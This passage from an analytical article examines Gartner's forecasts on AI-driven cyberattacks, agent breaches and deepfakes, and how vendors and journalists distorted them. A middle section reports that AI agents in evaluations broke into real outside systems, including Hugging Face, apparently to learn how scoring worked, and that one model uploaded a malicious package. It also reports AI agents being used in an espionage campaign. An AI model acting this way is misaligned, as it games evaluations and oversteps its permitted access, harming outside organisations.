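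This is strong evidence of what the models can do, and the price would deter very few criminals. But it doesn't show what share of real attacks use them, which also depends on who can get hold of such models, how well the safeguards work and whether older methods are still profitable. Guru and colleagues' accounts date from before these models, when few attackers used AI inside a victim's network. One who did ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found login keys inside the victims' systems and used them to move further in, while a human set the direction and controlled the final theft of data. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in the title of its November 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that agentic threat activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

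In April and May 2026, Gartner (2026) surveyed 316 senior executives and risk managers, who ranked AI's ability to discover software vulnerabilities as the top emerging risk. This risk had never appeared in Gartner's quarterly risk report before. The survey measures concern, so it supports the 17% forecast even less than Gartner's deepfake surveys do, which asked about incidents.

### Will a quarter of breaches come from the abuse of AI agents?

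The forecast about agents and breaches that Gartner presented in June 2026 dates back to October 22, 2024. Gartner (2024) predicted then that by 2028, 25% of enterprise breaches would be "traced back to AI agent abuse, from both external and malicious internal actors". It explained that outsiders and disgruntled employees would create agents to do harm. In November 2026, Zhang (2026) reported the same percentage and year in *Gartner预警* ("Gartner warns"), but gave poor management of machine permissions as the root cause.

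Those are different events, because an attacker's own agent can break into a company that has no agents, while badly managed permissions are a weakness in the company's own agents. Gartner kept the 25% figure even though its explanation changed and AI progressed rapidly for two years, which suggests that the figure is more a rough judgement than a calculation.

Several incidents in 2026 are hard to classify under Gartner's wording. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into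 real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

In ordinary English, "abuse" requires an abuser, and nobody told these agents to attack those companies. The title of Gartner's *Predicts 2026* report supports this reading because it lists "Ungoverned Sprawl and Abuses" of AI agents as two separate things. But the 2024 wording requires malice only for insiders. The agents were external to Hugging Face, so the case could count under a literal reading. The 2026 explanation fits Anthropic's cases better, since the models had network access that nobody meant to give them.

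Each case would also have to be a breach, which by Verizon's definition requires confirmed disclosure of data. One of the Claude models uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, which doesn't necessarily disclose any data. Most people would probably call these incidents accidents. A few cases make little difference to a percentage of thousands of breaches, but if agents cause many more accidents by 2028, the result could depend on whether accidents are counted.

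### Incident response and cost exhaustion

In March 2026, Gartner predicted that by 2028 half of all enterprise incident response effort would go to incidents involving custom-built AI applications. It argues that companies deploy these applications before testing them fully and that most security teams have no clear process for handling AI incidents, so each one takes longer. Such incidents could still be well under half of the total number. If they made up 20% of incidents and each took four times as much work as any other, they would account for half of the effort.

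The figure still looks high. For the forecast to hold, custom-built AI applications would have to require about as much attention within two years as ransomware, which featured in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's latest data. Gartner again did not define "involving", so an intruder who uses a stolen password to enter a company's in-house chatbot might count, even if the AI played no part. Gartner also gave no baseline for this forecast.

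Gartner expects cost exhaustion attacks, which deliberately drive up a victim's AI bill, to have hit 80% of the organisations that offer AI to the public by 2030. The forecast is less bold than it sounds, because one attack at any time before the deadline is enough. If every organisation had the same independent chance *p* of an attack each year, starting in 2027, the share attacked at least once in four years would be 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. This share reaches 80% when *p* is about 33%, although organisations that launch a chatbot in 2029 would have less time to be attacked.

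Gartner recommends that companies treat spending on tokens, the small units of text by which providers charge for AI use, as a security indicator. Companies can easily see a sudden rise in the bill but may not know what caused it. A badly written program that repeatedly sends the same question can raise the bill as much as an attacker does, but only the attacker's activity counts towards the 80%.

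## How did vendors and the press use the figures, and who checks them?

Many people who know these forecasts have probably seen them only in news stories or on security companies' websites, where the wording often differs from Gartner's. Changing even a few words can change what is being forecast.

### How the wording changed

Gartner predicted that 30% of enterprises would no longer consider face-based checks reliable "in isolation". iTnews reported that around 30% of businesses would no longer consider identity verification and authentication reliable, omitting that the prediction covered only face biometrics, and only when used alone. Its headline, "Traditional identity verification unusable by 2026", was even less accurate, because a check that is unreliable alone can still be useful in combination with others, and the other 70% of enterprises could still trust face-based checks alone.

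Gartner predicted that 30% of enterprises would no longer trust face biometric checks alone. Fudzilla's *A third of companies will be hit by deep fakes* (2024) instead said that criminals would trick 30% of the businesses that use face biometrics. If 400 out of 1,000 enterprises used these checks, Gartner's figure would mean 300 enterprises that don't trust them alone, while Fudzilla's would mean 120 fraud victims.

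Thailand Business News opened by saying that 30% of enterprises would move away from face biometrics, then said more accurately that they would stop relying on it alone. A bank that adds a device check to its selfie test, for example, still uses face biometrics. A CIO.com article quoted by CSUN, a Californian university, went further and said there was "no way to stop" injection attacks, although Gartner's release listed defences against them. Rolfe quoted the forecast in full, but under the headline *Generative AI threats driving momentum for biometric identity*, which is nearly the opposite of iTnews's headline.

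Gartner's headline was partly to blame, because only the text below it mentioned faces. SC Media's *Deepfakes will hurt 30% of organizations' trust in biometrics by 2026* clearly explained how an injection attack bypasses the camera, but it left out "in isolation" and took some of its evidence from identity vendors, including Onfido's figure of a 3,000% rise in deepfake fraud attempts in 2023. ITPro's *Firms need to implement hybrid liveness detection* kept "in isolation".

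National Technology News' headline *GenAI cyberattacks to grow by 17%, says Gartner* misreported the 17% forecast too, presenting a share of attacks as a growth rate, although the story's first sentence is correct. If 100 of 1,000 attacks involve AI today, 17% growth would bring that to 117, while a 17% share of the same total would be 170. The story also gave the period for Gartner's $212 billion security spending forecast as "the next three years" instead of 2025.

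The trade magazine CPA Practice Advisor ran the August 2024 release almost unchanged under the date June 24, 2025. *Gartner Predicts that 17% of Total Cyberattacks Will Involve Generative AI* (O'Bannon, 2025) kept the line under the table that dates the numbers to August 2024, but anyone who missed it would have thought the forecast was new.

Gartner itself reworded its account forecast. In March 2025, it wrote that AI agents would halve the time it takes to exploit "account exposures", but by September it was writing about the time needed to exploit "account takeovers". The first phrase suggests that the time starts with something like a leaked password, while the second suggests that it starts when the attacker already controls the account. A headline by Mitchell (2025), *AI to halve time needed for account takeover by 2027*, suggests that the time ends when the attacker gains control.

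The headline of Çelebi's (2025) *Sophos* credited the 62% from Gartner's deepfake survey to the security company Sophos, whose only visible part in the story was to supply an expert who commented on the results. Çelebi named Gartner only for a separate figure about attacks on AI applications. Infosecurity Magazine had correctly credited the survey to Gartner. Çelebi also reported that only 6% of the deepfake audio incidents led to business interruption, financial loss or loss of intellectual property, which makes the 62% less alarming.

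### What vendors get from Gartner's numbers

A vendor that sells protection against deepfakes has an obvious interest in warning about them, but the same warning looks neutral when it comes from Gartner.

ValidSoft sells voice biometrics, which recognise people by their speech. In April 2025, its *Gartner Report* (2025) cited the 30% forecast, acknowledged that it was about faces, said the same considerations applied to voices, and then promoted ValidSoft's own platform. Cloned voices are a real threat to voice biometrics, but the forecast was about trust in face checks and gives no figure for voice checks. ValidSoft also called the source "a recent Gartner report", although the forecast was 14 months old.

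Keepnet, which sells phishing simulations and security training, lists Gartner's 30% figure on a statistics page that also offers a free deepfake simulation. Ucar, its chief executive, labels the figure a prediction and warns readers not to combine Gartner's surveys. But the page's first sentence combines the 62% from the 2025 survey, which it dates to 2026, with the call figures from the 2026 survey.

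Other vendors use the 62% figure. KnowBe4's *Deepfake Attacks Have Targeted Nearly Two-Thirds of Organizations* (2025) repeated it to potential buyers of security training. Biometric Update's *iProov launches workforce security suite to counter deepfake-driven identity attacks* cited it in a story about a new product from iProov, a face verification vendor.

Gartner's *Content Compliance Policy* requires vendors to quote its research word for word, with the title and date, because a paraphrase could change the meaning. ValidSoft reworded the forecast and gave neither title nor date, so its version doesn't meet the current policy. Gartner Digital Markets, a Gartner subsidiary, says the media don't need its approval to quote its content, which may explain why the worst distortions of the 30% figure were in news stories.

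### What Gartner gets, and whether its research is independent

Gartner earns money from some of this marketing. Vendors can buy reprints of its reports and build campaigns around them with landing pages, blogs, emails and social media posts, according to Fred's *Content Compliance Checklist*, a help page for reprint customers. Daon, for example, offers readers a May 2026 Gartner report on deepfakes in return for their contact details. A report that makes a threat look serious is presumably easier to sell to companies that protect against it.

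Gartner also advises those companies on their products. On February 8, 2024, a week after the 30% forecast, it published *Emerging Tech* (Rakheja and Khan, 2024), a report for "product leaders" at identity-verification companies. The report called deepfakes a fundamental threat to identity verification and told these leaders to use their response to set their products apart. Khan was also the analyst quoted in the forecast, so the same person advised sellers on their response and told buyers to distrust face checks used alone.

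Vendors and analysts work closely together in the market for deepfake detection. Reality Defender, which sells detection software, said it had shared its methods and its view of the industry with Gartner for a report. In December 2025 Gartner named it the "company to beat" in deepfake detection, and Reality Defender advertised the result. In *Deepfake Detection Has a Market Map*, its chief executive, Colman, recalled that five years earlier most enterprises couldn't evaluate such products as a market, "let alone budget" for them. A Gartner market map helps every vendor on it by making both easier for enterprises.

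In a standard statement below the abstract of Rakheja and Khan's report, Gartner says it produces its research independently, "without input or influence from any third party". The part about input can't be literally true, because Gartner's *Deepfake Detection Market* lists consultations with providers among the sources for its vendor assessments, and analysts could hardly assess a product without talking to its maker. Gartner presumably means that vendors don't control the conclusions.

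There is some evidence for that weaker claim. Vendors presumably dislike some of Gartner's research, such as its 2026 warning about their accuracy claims for deepfake detection. *Predicts 2022* (Olyaei, Mandy and colleagues, 2022) forecast that by 2025 half of cybersecurity leaders would have tried and failed to drive decisions with cyber risk quantification, which expresses security risks in financial terms. It advised clients to be "very skeptical about vendor promises" in that market. Gartner's *Public Relations Policy* also bars its analysts from supplying custom quotes for vendors' press releases and from giving interviews for sponsored articles.

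The stronger criticism concerns Gartner's incentives, and it holds even if no vendor influenced a forecast. Gartner's main customers are technology buyers, but a security chief who needs a larger budget can use an alarming number just as a vendor can. Journalists like short, precise figures, and Gartner says the press quotes it thousands of times a year. Vendors, buyers and journalists therefore all reward striking forecasts about growing threats and have little reason to ask for modest ones. Gartner's internal peer review is a limited safeguard because the reviewers work for the same company. Gartner had more to gain from publishing the 30% and 17% figures than from saying it didn't know, though this doesn't show that either figure was too high.

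### Attack forecasts inside market forecasts

In the release that contained the 17% prediction, Gartner projected that security spending would rise 15.1%, from $183.9 billion in 2024 to $212 billion in 2025. It attributed the growth to factors including the threat environment, the move to the cloud, a shortage of skilled staff and the need to secure generative AI. Gartner didn't explain in the release whether or how the 17% prediction affected the spending projection.

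Gartner also said that generative AI would cause a "spike" in the resources needed to secure it, leading to a 15% rise in spending on security software. But the release's table shows that this spending had already grown by 13.6% in 2023 and was growing by 14.2% in 2024. At the 2024 rate, it would have reached about $99.9 billion in 2025, only about $0.8 billion less than the $100.7 billion that Gartner forecast. The table doesn't show a spike, though generative AI may already have added to the growth in 2024.

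The August 2026 forecast for securing AI has a similar structure. Gartner expected sales to rise by 68.7% in 2027 and to reach almost $7.7 billion in 2028. In the same release it predicted that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents would exploit weak access controls and prompt injection (hiding instructions in content an AI system reads). It said the need to protect AI models from such threats was driving demand for AI security products, and referred clients to a report on the "$16.4 Billion Opportunity in Securing AI", a phrase addressed to sellers.

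Gartner predicts on its deepfake detection page that enterprises will spend more than $25 billion authenticating content in 2030. It also says that treating deepfakes as a peripheral threat "guarantees severe client and customer losses". That wording is much stronger than Gartner's usual disclaimer, which describes its publications as opinions rather than statements of fact.

### Three earlier forecasts about deepfakes

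Some of Gartner's forecasts about deepfakes have passed their deadlines. In October 2017, Gartner (2017) predicted that by 2020 AI would create fake content faster than AI could detect it, "fomenting digital distrust". Daryl Plummer, the analyst quoted in the release, said that detection already lagged behind creation, so the forecast was mostly that an existing gap would persist or grow. Gartner gave no measure of AI's ability to do either. In its 2026 research, Gartner still describes generators as improving faster than detectors, which fits the forecast but is Gartner's own judgement rather than an independent check.

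An easier forecast to judge was that by 2023, 20% of account takeovers would use deepfakes. Vumetric's *The future of AI is not as rosy as some might think* (2021), a summary of a TechRepublic article, traces it to the Gartner report *Predicts 2021: Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on People and Society*.

*How Prepared Are You for a Deepfake Attack?* (Pennington, 2023), published on February 13, 2023, attributed the forecast to "a new report", although it was more than two years old. If "by 2023" meant before the year began, the deadline had already passed. The same text appeared on NAB Amplify, a site for the broadcasting industry, with a link to the TechRepublic article from January 2021. Most of its advice came from the chief executive of KnowBe4, who recommended training employees.

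The 20% was very probably too high. Most account takeovers need only a stolen password and a bot, and Gartner acknowledged in March 2025 that few high-profile deepfake cases had become public. Ucar also cites Pindrop, a voice-security company that analysed 1.2 billion calls to contact centres. Pindrop reported that deepfake fraud attempts rose by more than 1,300% in 2024, from about one a month to seven a day. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1,300% rise is 14-fold and a rise from one a month to seven a day is about 210-fold. Either way, deepfakes were rare in these calls before 2024. Pindrop's data doesn't cover takeovers through websites and apps, where a deepfake is usually unnecessary.

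*10 ways technology will change what it means to be human* (Kelly) lists a third forecast, which Gartner (2019) published in October 2019: by 2023, blockchain would authenticate "up to 30 percent" of world news and video content to counter deepfakes. This forecast could hardly fail, because any share from zero to 30% would fit it.

### Who keeps score?

Gartner reviews some of its predictions in its *Predicts* reports for clients, which can include a section called "A Look Back". The section presents one prediction that was wholly or largely right and one that missed. This is a poor measure of accuracy, because analysts who were right 10% of the time and 90% of the time could both fill it. Olyaei and colleagues included neither kind of prediction in the 2022 report on cybersecurity leadership, saying the topic was too new.

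Gartner promised that its webinar *Top Cybersecurity Predictions* (2026), recorded on May 13, 2026, would show which of its past predictions were accurate and which missed. The public page doesn't list those results, and viewers must register to watch. Gartner describes the retrospective as "brief", and the hour-long webinar also covers new predictions. In a session scheduled for December 7, *Top Cybersecurity Predictions for 2027 and Beyond* (2026), Gartner plans to explain how to tell whether a prediction will come true.

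Forrester, a rival research company, has published more of its results than Gartner has. *Reflections On 2020* graded five of Forrester's security predictions from A ("we were right and we have proof") to F ("this didn't happen"). Forrester gave itself one A, two Bs, a C and a D. The D was for a forecast that deepfakes would cost businesses more than $250 million in 2020, which Forrester called too early and hard to confirm.

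Forrester's grades were generous. The A was for predicting that a local government would seek disaster relief for ransomware damage. As evidence, Forrester cited state governments that had budgeted for incident response or trained police and National Guard members to help, but it cited no local government that had asked for relief. Readers can see this only because Forrester published its evidence next to the grade.

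Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* has the same strengths and weaknesses. It lists four hits and two misses, but calls them "some of" the results and includes none about security. One easily verified hit is that Starlink, the satellite internet service, passed 6 million subscribers. Another is doubtful. Forrester had predicted that three out of four companies building ambitious AI agent systems on their own would fail, but its evidence was a finding that 95% of organisations got no return on generative AI in general. Forrester's July 2026 check on its security predictions, *Predictions 2026* (2026), was available only to clients or for $300.

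Analysts at another firm, theCUBE Research, publicly graded their own forecasts in SiliconANGLE's *Grading our 2025 enterprise technology predictions* (2025). An outside project on GitHub scores Gartner's technology trends, but it has not yet scored its entry on *Preemptive Cybersecurity*, which covers Gartner's prediction that by 2030 half of all security spending will go to products that try to stop attacks before they start.
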